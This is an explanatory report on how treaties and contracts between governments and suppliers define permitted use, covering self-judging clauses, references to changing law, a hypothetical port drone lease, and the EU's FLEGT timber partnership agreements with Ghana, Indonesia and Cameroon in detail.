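# How agreements between governments and suppliers define permitted use, from timber and nuclear technology to frontier AI

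## What a definition of permitted use has to settle

Governments and suppliers, which may be companies or states, often agree in writing on how someone may use a resource or technology. A permitted-use definition is the part of the agreement that separates allowed uses from forbidden ones. Such definitions govern trade in timber, sales of nuclear fuel and reactors, licences for spyware, cloud computing contracts and, most recently, contracts that let a government put an AI system to "any lawful use".

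Suppliers and buyers both have reasons to want a definition of permitted use. A supplier of physical goods loses control of them on delivery, and a written limit gives it grounds to object later. The limit also protects the buyer, because a supplier that has agreed to it cannot easily add another partway through the contract. Timber is slightly different because the agreement covers use of the forest, meaning who may cut, where, and on what terms. Importing governments want to keep out illegally cut wood, and exporting governments want a market for legally cut wood.

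### Treaties, contracts and usage policies

A treaty binds states, and as a rule only states can enforce it. Under the usual procedure described in *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), only a state injured by a breach may complain, and it must do so through diplomacy or a dispute procedure that the states have accepted. If the complaint succeeds, the other state owes restitution or, failing that, money or an apology. Because these remedies are hard to obtain, international law also permits some self-help, such as suspending foreign aid.

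A party to a two-state treaty can also end or suspend it after a "material breach" by the other side, under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The text reprinted by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization defines a material breach as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. A definition of permitted use will often be such a provision.

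A contract between a state and a company is not a treaty, even when diplomacy helped produce it. Iran granted the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company a concession in 1933, after the League of Nations had mediated. When Iran later nationalised its oil, Britain went to the International Court of Justice. According to the Court's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*, Britain argued that the 1933 agreement was both a concession contract and a treaty between the two states. The Court rejected this argument in July 1952. According to *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company v Idemitsu Kosan Kabushiki Kaisha*, a later case in Japan, it held that the agreement was a private-law agreement between a government and a foreign corporation.

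So a company that supplies a government generally has to enforce the contract itself, and its ability to do so depends heavily on which law governs the contract and who hears disputes. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment (CCSI, 2026) recommends that contracts between states and investors name the host state's law and require arbitrators to apply it as that state's own courts would. Otherwise, it warns, arbitrators may apply international standards that protect investors more than domestic law does. This is sensible advice for a country worried about a mining company, but it is less reassuring for a supplier worried about how a government will use its product, because the government can change the law that governs the contract.

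A usage policy is a set of rules that a supplier writes and publishes on what customers may do with its product. The supplier can usually change the policy without customers' agreement. The policy binds a customer only as far as the customer's contract incorporates it, and the supplier enforces it mainly by stopping the service. A government with enough bargaining power can refuse the policy and negotiate its own wording instead.

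The people affected by the use usually have no part in any of this. CCSI's *Beyond Boilerplate* points out that contracts for mines and infrastructure often last for decades and shape the lives of communities that were not involved in the negotiations.

### Five questions

Whatever form the agreement takes, anyone who has to apply a permitted-use definition to a real case needs answers to five questions:

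1. What counts as permitted?
2. Which version of the law applies?
3. What evidence shows compliance?
4. Who decides a disputed case?
5. What follows a breach?

Negotiators tend to focus on which uses are permitted, because that is the part they can announce. Even a definition that sets out permitted uses very well can fail if nobody has the records needed to check compliance, or if the only person entitled to read them works for the party under suspicion.

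### Law, purposes and quantities

Agreements commonly define permitted use by referring to existing law, listing purposes, or setting a measurable quantity, and many combine these methods.

Referring to existing law is attractive because it spares the parties an argument about ethics and much of the drafting. But "the law" is rarely a single, clear standard. The fullest treatment of this problem comes from forestry, in the European Commission's *What is legal timber?* (2007), a briefing note by an expert group that the Commission convened (the note does not state official positions). Most countries have many laws that touch on forests, and checking a log against all of them would be extremely onerous. The experts consider compliance with harvest rights essential to a definition of legal timber, but probably not compliance with road traffic law. Laws can also contradict each other, as a review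 in Indonesia found with statutes and ministerial decrees, and this can make full compliance impossible. Some forest laws also shut local people out of the forests they live from, so a strict reading of "legal" makes subsistence an offence.

The experts therefore want the producing country to choose which laws count, after wide consultation, and they set three criteria for the resulting definition. It must be clear which laws and regulations the definition includes and excludes, each included law must have a clear test of evidence, and there should be a practical way to carry out that test in the field. The experts were writing about logs, but none of the criteria is specific to wood. The criteria don't cover who decides a dispute or what happens after a breach.

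A list of purposes lets the parties name what they care about, but it relies on words that can have more than one meaning. *Constructive Ambiguity* (Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai, 2015) gives the example of a broadcasting licence limited to "free TV". The phrase often refers to channels that anyone with an aerial can receive, but it can also cover the basic tier of a cable subscription. One act can also serve several purposes, and an outsider can observe the act much more easily than the reason for it.

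A measurable quantity, such as a cap on emissions, avoids most of this, because an inspector with the right instrument can check whether the limit has been met. But a number that is easy to check can still be a poor limit. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who would normally do 50 miles per hour and who take "slowly" to mean ten below that. An instruction to "drive slowly" would bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would not slow them at all.

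### Which law, and as of when

A definition that refers to law needs to specify which version of the law applies. This can be the law as it stood when the parties signed (a fixed reference) or the law at the time of use (a moving reference).

The choice is mostly administrative if neither party makes the law, but it becomes serious when the user is a government. A supplier that accepts a moving reference accepts in advance whatever that government's legislature (or, on some matters, its ministries) may later allow, so the permitted uses can widen without anyone reopening the contract. A fixed reference prevents this, but officials then have to follow both the current law and the preserved one, and they may fairly ask why a private company should be able to hold them to a statute that voters have since changed. If the law becomes stricter, a fixed reference also leaves the contract permitting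 something that the law now forbids.

The timber experts recommend something in between, a process for reviewing the definition when a government amends or repeals one of the listed laws, when it issues a new law that may be relevant, or when experience shows that a test is impractical. The parties would then decide whether to change the definition after a change in the law, rather than having it change automatically.

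### Rules, standards and evidence

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", from standards, such as "do not drive recklessly". Drafters decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, but they leave a court or another decision-maker to decide afterwards what a standard requires, based on the particular facts.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for judges who later assess what they did. When people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to them, their conduct is more likely to reflect that rule than a standard whose content a judge determines only after they act. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since both rules and standards can be simple or complex.

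The most important cost in defining permitted use is probably the cost of proof. As Scott and Triantis (2005) note in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, courts see most conduct only indirectly, through evidence. A vague term such as "best efforts" leaves the court to choose that evidence later, while a precise term lets the parties choose it themselves but takes longer to draft. A verifier is a document, record or measurement that shows whether a user has met one requirement of a definition. By naming their verifiers in advance, parties do what the timber experts' test of evidence calls for. Otherwise, they may discover during a dispute that nobody kept the record they need.

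### Who decides

A vague definition can still be effective if an independent body has authority to interpret it. The founding competition rules of the European Economic Community were mostly imprecise, as Abbott and colleagues point out, but the European courts had authority to interpret them and over time produced a rich body of law. A precise definition can work without such a body. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests was binding and quite precise, and it gave almost no authority to any third party. A vague rule with no independent interpreter is more worrying. Abbott and colleagues observe that in most areas of international relations, actors themselves interpret the imprecise norms meant to govern their conduct.

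Some agreements include a self-judging clause, which lets the party it is meant to restrain decide what it means. *If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese, 2009) identifies the typical wording as "if the state considers", "in the state's opinion" or "if the state determines". A government will sign a binding agreement more readily if such a clause lets it get out when its security is at stake, but the danger is that it will get out for other reasons.

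A few words can change the outcome of a dispute, as the cases in Eichberger's *Self-judgment in international law* (2024) show. When Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the United States relied on a treaty exception for measures "necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The Court held that it could review the claim because the text did not refer to what a party "considers necessary". The United States responded by making the "considers" wording standard in its investment treaties, and other states did the same. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (2022) counts 148 investment agreements with self-judging security exceptions since 2005.

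Courts then began to review even those clauses. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the International Court of Justice held that a state using such a clause must still act in good faith, and found that France had. Panels of the World Trade Organization went further and required a state to give reasons and show at least a plausible link between the measure and the security interest. Saudi Arabia failed that test on its refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was copying a Qatari channel, because the panel could not see how a prosecution would have forced any Saudi body to deal with Qataris. Saudi Arabia appealed to an appellate body that had stopped functioning, so the decision never became binding. Some states have used still firmer wording. Under a footnote in the 2006 trade agreement between Peru and the United States, a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" once a party invokes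 it.

These rulings concern treaties, and courts may treat a contract under national law differently. Good-faith review also requires a court with jurisdiction and somebody entitled to bring a case. Without those, an ordinary vague word has much the same effect as "if the state considers".

### Vagueness on purpose

Some vague wording is deliberate rather than the result of bad drafting. Negotiators call this constructive ambiguity, a term often credited to Henry Kissinger. According to Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai, it reduces time spent haggling over remote events, saves deals that would otherwise collapse, leaves room to adapt, and preserves some trust. *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (Thomas, 2023) adds more tactical reasons. A precise term may reveal confidential information or help the other side find a way around the rule. It may also send a bad signal,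 a concern that *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) examines in company acquisitions. For example, a party that insists on defining "misuse" in great detail may make the other side wonder what it expects to happen.

The advice diverges when the term is central to the deal. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai think ambiguity belongs in terms about unlikely or insignificant events and is generally unwarranted in central ones. Thomas also favours precision for central provisions but considers strategic advantage first, so a party that gains materially from a vague term should choose it whether or not the term is central. The advice differs because Thomas is advising one party, while Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai are asking what serves the transaction. They also assume that the parties are sophisticated and have roughly equal bargaining power, which may not be true of a government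 and its supplier.

The water-sharing annex to the peace agreement between Israel and Jordan shows both the benefit and the risk of ambiguity. *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (Fischhendler, 2008) found that the negotiators deliberately left several terms ambiguous. Some of these ambiguities allowed each government to present the treaty differently at home, and others left room to adjust the allocation in a future crisis without renegotiating. A companion study of what happened in practice, *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (Fischhendler, 2008), found that when politics and water supply were both unstable, clarifying a term stopped being a technical matter between two water authorities and became much harder. Past a certain threshold, a disagreement over wording could quickly turn into a conflict.

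### A port and its drones

Suppose a state-owned port leases drones from a manufacturer, and the contract permits "lawful inspection" without defining it. Looking for cracks in a crane is clearly inspection. Then, during a strike, a manager sends a drone to check the fence by the main gate, and it films a broken panel along with the faces of forty pickets. The manufacturer objects that this is surveillance, but the port considers it inspection.

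When the contract is signed, the law forbids filming workers without notice, but parliament repeals that provision by the second year. If "lawful" is a fixed reference to the law at signing, the flight breaches the contract although it is no longer an offence, whereas a moving reference to the law at the time of the flight would allow it. The word alone doesn't settle which the parties meant. The port holds the flight logs, which would record where the drone went and when its camera was running, but not why. The port's own lawyer first decides whether the flight was allowed, and that decision is final unless the manufacturer goes to court. Even if the manufacturer wins, it may have trouble proving any loss, because the people with a grievance are the pickets, who did not sign the contract.

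A tighter clause would allow flights over the cranes, piers and fences marked on an attached map, with cameras off within 50 metres of the gates. It would cite the privacy statute as it stood at signing. An outside inspector would receive the logs every month and could suspend the lease. This clause passes the timber experts' three tests and also settles who decides whether a use is permitted and what happens after a breach. But it would take longer to negotiate, and it would not allow the drones to fly to a ship that had run onto rocks 200 metres beyond the edge of the map.

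## Timber: how the European Union and producer countries defined legal wood

The European Union wanted to keep illegally cut wood off its market but had no agreed definition of "illegal timber". It based the definition on each producing country's own law, then made that definition part of a binding trade treaty called a Voluntary Partnership Agreement (VPA). Countries can choose whether to sign a VPA, but once a country has signed one and its licensing scheme is running, it may send the EU only wood with an export licence certifying it as legal.

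### Why national law supplied the definition

Governments had first tried to agree on what sustainable forestry meant. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, talks on a global forest agreement broke down at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Developing countries defended their right to exploit their own forests, while richer countries wanted to discourage them from clearing forests as the Global North had. The governments settled for a non-binding commitment to manage forests for the "social, economic, ecological, cultural and spiritual needs" of present and future generations. Customs officers could not check a timber shipment against that commitment. Private certification schemes followed, but they remained niche and spread mostly in the Global North.

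Illegal logging looked more manageable than unsustainable logging because every country already had forest laws. Policymakers assumed that a definition of sustainability would be set from the top down, with little input from producer countries, and would be hard to write without a global standard. A definition of legality based on national law seemed easier to establish, and was probably easier for producer governments to accept, since they would be promising to enforce rules they had already made.

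The European Commission set out the plan in *Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT)* (2003), which gave FLEGT export licences their name. From 2013, a separate EU regulation prohibited placing illegally harvested timber on the EU market and required importers to investigate their sources. Wood with a FLEGT licence automatically met that regulation, which gave importers a reason to prefer it.

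A definition of legal wood based on a country's own law inherits that law's faults. Forest Peoples Programme's *Human Rights and Timber Supply Chains* (2016) found that, apart from labour standards and one reference in the Republic of the Congo's text, none of the signed VPAs' legality annexes referred to international human rights law. Wood can therefore count as legal even if loggers ignored a right that the country's statutes don't protect. National law did sometimes supply useful requirements. Liberia's annex, for example, requires the informed consent of all communities within three kilometres of a proposed logging concession. An inspector can check this with a map and signed papers, but the indicator gives no say to a village four kilometres away that hunts in the same forest.

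### Drafting the definition

The producing country has to request negotiations for a Voluntary Partnership Agreement (VPA), according to the EU FLEGT Facility's *Introduction to FLEGT*. Forest Trends, a forest policy organisation, says that before formal talks the country should have begun a credible process at home to identify the relevant laws and detailed verifiers, the evidence used to check compliance. So the argument over what "legal" meant began among a country's own ministries, companies and campaigners.

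The drafters first had to find the laws. *The Voluntary Partnership Agreement (VPA) process in Central and West Africa* (2014), a study of eight countries by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that legal texts were hard to obtain because existing collections were mostly incomplete or out of date. The drafters then chose which laws to include in the definition. Ghana, the first country to sign a VPA, described its definition as a "subset" of the laws on harvesting, processing and exporting timber. Its list includes constitutional articles on land held by traditional authorities, statutes on tax and social security, and a 1979 decree against granting felling rights in cocoa farms.

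Consultation varied in quality. The Democratic Republic of the Congo set up a commission of 33 members, including five from the National Assembly, which worked mostly in groups of about six. In the Republic of the Congo, the government chose the two civil society representatives itself. They did not defend the views of the organisations they were supposed to represent, and those organisations eventually had them replaced. Ministries also had to work together, since a forestry ministry cannot decide what counts as complying with tax or labour law.

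Industry had seats in these negotiations but often no common position, because companies competed with each other and differed in size, nationality and commitment to sustainable management. FAO notes that a minority of companies, often a significant one, stayed away because they lacked the time or the interest. The drafting lost useful expertise as a result, since certified companies already had tracking systems and knew which checks worked in a forest. FAO recommends involving these practitioners so that negotiators don't choose unworkable methods.

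The drafters also had to decide whether the definition covered timber sold domestically. Ghana's negotiators included it because small-scale loggers supplied about 84 percent of the domestic market and cut about 2.5 million cubic metres a year, compared with an authorised cut of 1 million for the formal industry. The Central African Republic left its domestic market out. Covering domestic sales makes it harder to pass illegal wood through a mill that also exports, but FAO thinks it is one reason the agreements took so long to put into practice.

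Contradictions and gaps in the law were harder to handle. FAO advises basing the definition wholly on existing law, including even contradictory or unworkable decrees, so that the problems are visible when reform begins. This helps reformers but is awkward for a company that needs a licence before the law is reformed. Private certifiers can give a company time to correct a minor fault, but the legality definitions do not allow for gradual progress.

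The Central African Republic's drafters wrote that the legal reference was "yet to be created" where no law supported a requirement, and they listed the missing texts in another annex. Ghana's drafters listed areas for reform, including the practice of issuing salvage permits in areas where another company already held the logging contract. Salvage permits are meant for trees on land being cleared for roads, housing or farms. Cameroon's officials later wrote a decree on certificates of legality, but the documents it required did not fully match the treaty's verifiers, which set out the evidence for legal wood, because some of those verifiers were not applied or could not be.

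Cameroon, the Central African Republic, the Republic of the Congo and Ghana tested their definitions in field trials, which were meant to catch problems early. The trials assessed logging companies' compliance, but FAO thinks they were most useful for showing whether governments could carry out the checks. Some verifiers were impossible to measure because the law did not work in practice, the requirements were inconsistent, or the documents were unavailable. FAO recommends running a trial when most of the system is settled but negotiators can still change it, because a bad result looks like an attack on the deal once everyone has agreed.

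### How Ghana's Annex II works

The *Voluntary Partnership Agreement between the European Community and the Republic of Ghana*, in force since December 2009, puts almost all of its definition of legal timber in Annex II. Under the main text, timber is legally produced if its harvest or import, and its production, complied with the legislation in that annex. Another article makes the annexes an integral part of the treaty, so Annex II binds both sides as firmly as the main text.

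A typical legality definition has four levels: principles, criteria, indicators and verifiers. Ghana's has no separate level for indicators. Annex II lists seven principles, the criteria under each and the relevant laws. A table in Annex V names the office responsible for each criterion, the procedure it follows and the "outputs", the documents that serve as verifiers. The entries below come from the current annexes (Joint Monitoring and Review Mechanism 2025). The Mechanism, the committee that oversees the treaty, adopted them in 2023, and the EU published them in 2025.

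| Principle | Criterion | Law cited | Who checks | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source of timber | 1.2 Landowner, individual or group gave written consent | Timber Resources Management Act, section 4; 2017 timber regulations, regulation 5 | Forest Services Division | District notices, written consent, minutes, arbitration records |
| 3. Harvesting | 3.4 Timber matches the authorised species and volumes or numbers | 2017 timber regulations, regulations 59 and 61 | Forest Services Division | Approved list of trees, completed Tree Information Form |
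| 4. Transport | 4.2 Timber moved within the permitted periods | 2017 timber regulations, regulation 57 | Timber Industry Development Division | Conveyance certificates |
| 5. Processing | 5.2 Industrial relations conform to legal standards | Labour Act, sections 118–124, and factory and health rules | Timber Industry Development Division, Labour Department | Work instructions; training, insurance and accident records |
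| 7. Fiscal obligations | 7.4 No default on corporate income tax | Internal Revenue Act, section 7 | Both divisions | Tax clearance certificate, payment receipts |

The remaining principles cover the allocation of timber rights and the licensing of traders.

Some verifiers match their criteria much better than others. An official can compare the species and number of logs with an approved list. But the verifiers for "industrial relations" concern safety and insurance, and would reveal little about, say, a company that dismissed workers for joining a union.

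The definition also leaves unclear exactly which laws it covers. Annex II introduces its list of laws with "Those include", and the list omits the Labour Act that criterion 5.2 cites. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether an unlisted law counts. In its 2007 briefing note, the European Commission had wanted definitions to remove this uncertainty.

### One log, from harvesting right to licence

Before a company can fell a tree in a Ghanaian forest reserve, it needs a right to harvest there. It bids against other companies, and an evaluation committee reports on the bids. The Forestry Commission, the state agency that regulates the industry, recommends a winner. The minister then signs a Timber Utilisation Contract, and parliament ratifies it. The company must also sign a Social Responsibility Agreement with the communities that own the land, and deposit a copy with the Commission.

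The landowners should have consented by then. Officials post notices locally for 21 days, and anyone with an interest in the land consents in writing. But for land inside a reserve, the procedure under criterion 1.2 treats consent as "embodied in the reserve management plan", which the Commission's own Forest Services Division handles. Outside reserves, landowners and affected farmers consent in writing to the harvest itself. The evidence of consent is therefore weaker for tree 214, which is inside a reserve, than it would be for a tree outside one.

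Next, large companies survey their own contract areas, and the Commission does it for smaller companies. The surveyors record each tree's species, diameter and position. Officials choose which trees the company may cut, and another branch of the Commission, the Resource Management Support Centre, endorses the list. Tree 214 is on the list and stands outside the protected strips, which extend 25 metres on each side of streams and 50 metres on each side of rivers.

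When the company fells the tree, a supervisor from the Forest Services Division measures it and records it on a Tree Information Form. The stump gets a numbered label. The company cuts the trunk into logs and marks each one with the reserve, the compartment, the tree's survey number, the company's own property mark and a log number, starting with 1 for the butt log. Officials check the form against the approved list before they authorise a conveyance certificate for the truck. If tree 214 were not on the list, they should refuse to authorise the certificate for its logs.

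The truck may travel only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. on working days unless the company has special permission, and inspectors make unannounced checks along the road. When the company has finished logging the whole compartment, the Commission audits it to confirm, among other things, that the company took only listed trees, though the log may have reached the mill by then.

The original treaty barred exports of raw logs other than teak, so the mill saws the log into boards, the stage at which wood is hardest to trace. The mill declares each day which logs it processed and how much timber they produced. The tracking system then estimates how many boards the logs should have produced, using a conversion factor that depends on diameter, species and quality. If the figures don't match, an inspector fills out an embargo form. A conversion factor that overestimates output could let boards from unrecorded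 trees go unnoticed.

Finally, the exporter applies to the Timber Industry Development Division for a FLEGT licence, submitting the labels of the bundles it wants to ship. By this point the company must have paid its felling fees, ground rent, export levy and income tax. The central database produces a history of the timber, and the division issues the licence if neither the tracking system nor the legal checks show a discrepancy. The licence lasts for up to three months and can be extended by one month.

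At the European port, the national authority checks that the licence is valid and matches the shipment to within 10 percent by volume or weight. It doesn't investigate whether the landowners consented or the mill was safe. It relies on Ghana's licence for that, and therefore on the offices that produced the records behind it.

### Verification, audit and disputes

A note in the Commission's FLEGT Briefing Notes describes the outcomes that verification must achieve and lets each country choose the means, including the kind of organisation that does the verifying. Ghana gave the job to a new Timber Validation Department, which compares records from the whole supply chain and audits both companies and officials.

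The department is supposed to be independent, but it is part of the Forestry Commission, as are the divisions that approve felling and issue licences. The committee that safeguards its independence includes the judiciary, customs, police, civil society and industry, and the Commission's chief executive chairs it. Complaints about verification go to that committee, so a community that thinks the Commission accepted false evidence of consent would complain to a body led by the Commission's own head.

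To address this problem, the treaty provides for an Independent Monitor, which Ghana hires after consulting the EU. The monitor must have no commercial or organisational ties to the EU, Ghana's forest regulators or the timber companies. It looks for weaknesses in the system as a whole and refers complaints to the joint committee, but it has no power under the treaty to cancel a licence. Before licensing could start, the two sides also had to commission an independent assessment and then agree on a start date. This gave the EU considerable leverage over the system's design until licensing began.

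The joint committee has equal representation and meets at least once a year. It reviews the monitor's reports, publishes an annual report and tries to resolve disagreements. If an EU authority doubts a licence, it can ask Ghana for more information, and it must refuse the licence if it gets no answer within 21 days. The European Community and Ghana agreed that if they dispute the treaty's meaning, they will consult for two months, give the committee another two, and then try mediation if they wish. After that, either side can start arbitration before a panel of three, whose decision is binding and final.

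Annex II is therefore not a self-judging clause, because neither government has final authority over what the definition means. But in practice, a government that dislikes the process can leave it before the arbitrators rule. A dispute that used every deadline would take about 13 months, not counting mediation, while either side can suspend the treaty on 30 days' notice or end it on 12 months' notice. A side that suspends the treaty must give reasons but need not prove a breach.

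In *Experimentalist interactions*, Zeitlin and Overdevest (2021) see this loose enforcement as part of the design. They call the EU's scheme "experimentalist", meaning that the participants set broad goals, let local bodies pursue them in their own way, review the results together and revise the rules. The threat of losing access to the EU market is meant more to make reluctant governments and companies cooperate than to punish each breach of a fixed rule. This interpretation fits the treaty's text well. It also means the system depends on both sides continuing to want the EU market, and Chatham House notes that the EU's weight in the timber trade has shrunk as China's has grown.

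### Changing the annex

Each side must approve amendments to the main text of the treaty under its own procedures, but the joint committee can change the annexes itself. Because the definition of legal wood is in an annex, it is much easier to update than an ordinary treaty provision, and a few officials can change it without a new ratification.

Ghana's annex seems to refer to fixed versions of the country's laws, though a committee can change the annex. It cites laws by number and lists several amending acts separately, which suggests that later amendments do not enter the definition automatically. Ghana issued new timber regulations in 2017, but the committee did not decide to replace the annex until September 2023, when it cited legal and technical changes since the treaty was concluded. For about six years, the treaty apparently cited older regulations than the ones officials were applying.

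The 2023 revision corrected some poor drafting. The original definition required a company to hold a salvage permit "or" comply with the statutory rules on forest operations. Read literally, this allowed a company to follow the rules without holding a permit. The list of principles required both, so the wording probably did little harm, but the new text makes compliance an explicit condition for every supplier. The revision also added detailed rules for plantations and imported wood.

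The revision also expanded the list of acceptable harvesting rights. The original annex referred to contracts that parliament had ratified after competitive bidding, along with salvage permits and replacement rights. The new annex adds small contracts that don't need ratification, contracts converted from old leases and permits, and rights that a company acquires when the state sells off a business. The documents required for a converted lease don't include a record of bidding or of a vote in parliament. The Joint Monitoring and Review Mechanism presented the amendments as reflecting positive changes in Ghana's legislation, and some of them may only have spelled out rights that the law already recognised. But Ghana's original reform list had included old leases as a problem, so the revision accepted as legal a type of right that the country had marked for reform.

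That reform list remains in the annex almost unchanged. In both versions, the reforms are expected to be complete "in the next five years", although nearly 14 years separate the treaty's entry into force from the revision. Evidently, the committee could update citations and procedures but could not make Ghana reform its laws. The annex gives the EU no specific remedy if the five years pass without the reforms.

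### How the definition reaches companies

Only Ghana and the EU, which signed the treaty, can use its dispute procedure. A sawmill that fails to get a licence cannot take either of them to arbitration under the treaty and has to use Ghana's complaints system. Yet almost everything in the definition of legal wood describes something a company must do or a document it must hold.

The obligations bind companies through domestic law and their own contracts. The 2017 regulations cover legality licensing, and the Social Responsibility Agreement forms part of the logging contract. The most immediate sanction is commercial, since a company without a licence cannot sell to the EU. The 2023 annex sets precise rules for marking logs but does not specify what happens to a company that marks one falsely. It left the detailed handling of non-compliance to a pilot phase, to be based on existing enforcement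 procedures.

Companies also carry much of the cost. They keep the daily records, and importers pay for any extra checks at the European border unless national law provides otherwise. The EU offered to help set up the licensing systems but not to run them, because it assumed that a more profitable timber industry would cover the running costs. Ghana likewise expects fees on the industry to fund its verification department in the long term. Not all of this expense comes from the Voluntary Partnership Agreements (VPAs), because many of the underlying duties existed before them. According to FAO, the VPA accounted for only a third of the cost of the Republic of the Congo's system.

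### Indonesia's existing system

Indonesia already had a national system for verifying legal timber, the *Sistem Verifikasi Legalitas Kayu* (SVLK), when it concluded its VPA with the EU. Government, industry and civil society had developed it together, and the agreement adopted it. Britain copied the agreement almost exactly while preparing to leave the EU. The British version, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Voluntary Partnership Agreement* (2019), recognises the SVLK by name in its preamble and defines a FLEGT licence as an Indonesian "V-Legal" document, which certifies that a shipment is legal. The annexes to Ghana's VPA, by contrast, describe many procedures that officials "will" develop.

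Each country's existing system also shaped its definition. Ghana has one set of principles for all its timber, while Indonesia has five legality standards, one each for large concessions on state land, community forests on state land, privately owned forests, land outside the permanent forest zones, and processors and traders. A villager who cuts trees on private land in Indonesia needs no harvesting permit, so it would make little sense to ask for one as evidence. Indonesia also agreed to verify timber for its domestic market and for other export markets, while Ghana promised only to "endeavour" to verify wood sold at home.

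The standards list principles, criteria, indicators, verifiers and related regulations side by side. For a large concession, one indicator requires the authorities to have approved the company's work plan. Its verifiers include the approved annual plan, a map of the areas where logging is forbidden, and evidence that the company has followed that map on the ground. This combination is stronger than a document alone, because an auditor can walk to the boundary and look for stumps. Other entries are weaker. For example, the verifier for the indicator that a company does not employ minors is that "there are no underage workers", which repeats the requirement without naming a record that could prove it, such as a payroll or an identity document.

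Indonesia's definition is also more open to changes in the law. A footnote in the standard for large concessions extends its references to "subsequent amendments" of the listed regulations. Many of these regulations are ministerial, so a minister can change what a requirement means in practice without asking parliament or the joint committee. Changing the criteria and verifiers, which are in the annex, still takes a consensus of both sides on the committee. Because the standard includes later amendments, Indonesia avoids the mismatch that Ghana had after 2017, but the importing side has to watch for changes in Indonesian regulations that it has, in effect, accepted in advance.

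## Timber: what the agreements achieved and why two were ended

Two countries export timber to the EU under FLEGT licences: Indonesia, since November 2016, and Ghana, since August 2025. The EU has decided to end its VPAs with Cameroon and Liberia, neither of which ever issued a licence. There are ten VPAs in all, according to *As the EU terminates the EU-Liberia Voluntary Partnership Agreement* by Fern, a forest campaign group based in Brussels. So most partner countries negotiated a definition of legal timber but have not licensed exports under it.

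### Ghana's first licences

Ghana signed its VPA in November 2009 and took almost 16 years to issue a licence. An independent assessment in December 2020 concluded that the system was not ready, according to Forest Trends. In mid-2025, parliament ratified 131 Timber Utilisation Contracts. EEAS's *Ghana Breaks New Ground in Forest Governance* (2025), a joint statement by the EU's mission and Ghana's Forestry Commission, calls this the final regulatory hurdle.

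That hurdle was partly due to the definition. Ghanaian law also allowed a minister to grant these logging contracts without parliament's approval, which civil society groups considered contrary to good governance. Hewitt (2013) reports in *Identifying Illegality in Timber from Forest Conversion* that the drafters worded the definition to exclude wood from contracts granted that way. The definition was therefore stricter than the law, and the state had to bring its own contracts into line with it before licensing could start. Parliament ratified so many at about the same time that it was probably clearing a backlog rather than scrutinising each contract.

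The system went live on 15 August 2025, and the Forestry Commission presented the first six licences to five companies four days later. EU customs began requiring the licences on 8 October, according to *FLEGT Licensing System-Ghana*, a notice from Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria.

Between 1 September 2025 and 30 April 2026, Ghana issued 572 licences for 27,881 cubic metres of timber products worth €16.14 million. These figures, which Forest Trends republished, come from the Timber Industry Development Division, which also issues the licences. At that pace, Ghana would export about €24 million of licensed timber in a year. That is at least plausible, because *Ghana comes to CIB 2026*, from the tropical timber trade association ATIBT, puts the EU's trade in Ghana's value-added wood products at nearly €26 million in 2024. The two figures may not cover quite the same products, but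 comparing them gives no sign that licensing has yet expanded the trade.

Licensed exports are also a small share of the timber Ghana supplies. Ghana supplied 952,000 cubic metres of timber and timber products to domestic and foreign buyers in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Ghana Earns $260m From Timber Exports, Domestic Sales in 2025* (2026). At the current pace, licensed exports would total about 42,000 cubic metres a year, or between 4 and 5 percent of the 2025 supply.

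### Indonesia's reversal in 2020

In February 2020, a little over three years after Indonesia began granting FLEGT licences, its trade ministry issued a regulation that would have let companies export wood products without the licence, known in Indonesia as a V-Legal document. The regulation was due to take effect in late May, but the ministry revoked it about two weeks before then.

A minister can amend many of the regulations behind Indonesia's definition, but the licence is an obligation in the treaty itself, and a state cannot use its own later law to excuse breaching a treaty. In practice, the minister could still have told Indonesian ports to stop asking for the licence. But exporters without one would have lost access to the EU market, because EU law prohibits importing timber from a licensing country without a licence.

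The treaty did therefore restrain a change in national law without the use of arbitrators, but how much credit it deserves is less certain. Indonesia's forestry ministry and civil society groups also opposed the change, and the country had its own legality system before it had a VPA. The restraint also depended on the buyer being in the EU, since port authorities outside Europe would have had no reason to turn away undocumented shipments on the EU's behalf.

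### Cameroon: an unfinished system

Cameroon's VPA entered into force in December 2011. Its schedule allowed three to four years for reforming the law and building the control and tracking systems, with licensing expected within five years. In October 2024, with no licences issued, the European Commission proposed ending the agreement. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) gives several kinds of failure as reasons.

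Part of the problem was the definition, or at least the law it relied on. Cameroon began revising its 1994 forest law in 2008, but the bill did not reach parliament until June 2024, according to the Congo Basin Forest Partnership's *Analysis of the new forest law* (2024). The Commission also complained that companies were still logging partly under *ventes de coupe*, small logging titles that do not require a management plan. If national law allows such titles, the Commission was objecting to the law itself rather than to a breach of it.

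Tracking and administration failed more plainly. Hewitt found in 2013 that Cameroon's definition had detailed tests for how officials granted each type of permit. In practice, oil palm companies could operate in forests without showing clear permits from the forest authorities, and different ministries could grant mining, farming and logging rights over the same land. By 2024 the national control systems were still not working. The electronic tracking system, SIGIF2, lacked its module for verifying legality, and nobody had independently audited progress on the rest. Fern's *Concerns about the termination of the Cameroon-EU Voluntary Partnership Agreement* (2025) reports that relations between Cameroon and the EU deteriorated from 2018 to 2023, especially over SIGIF2.

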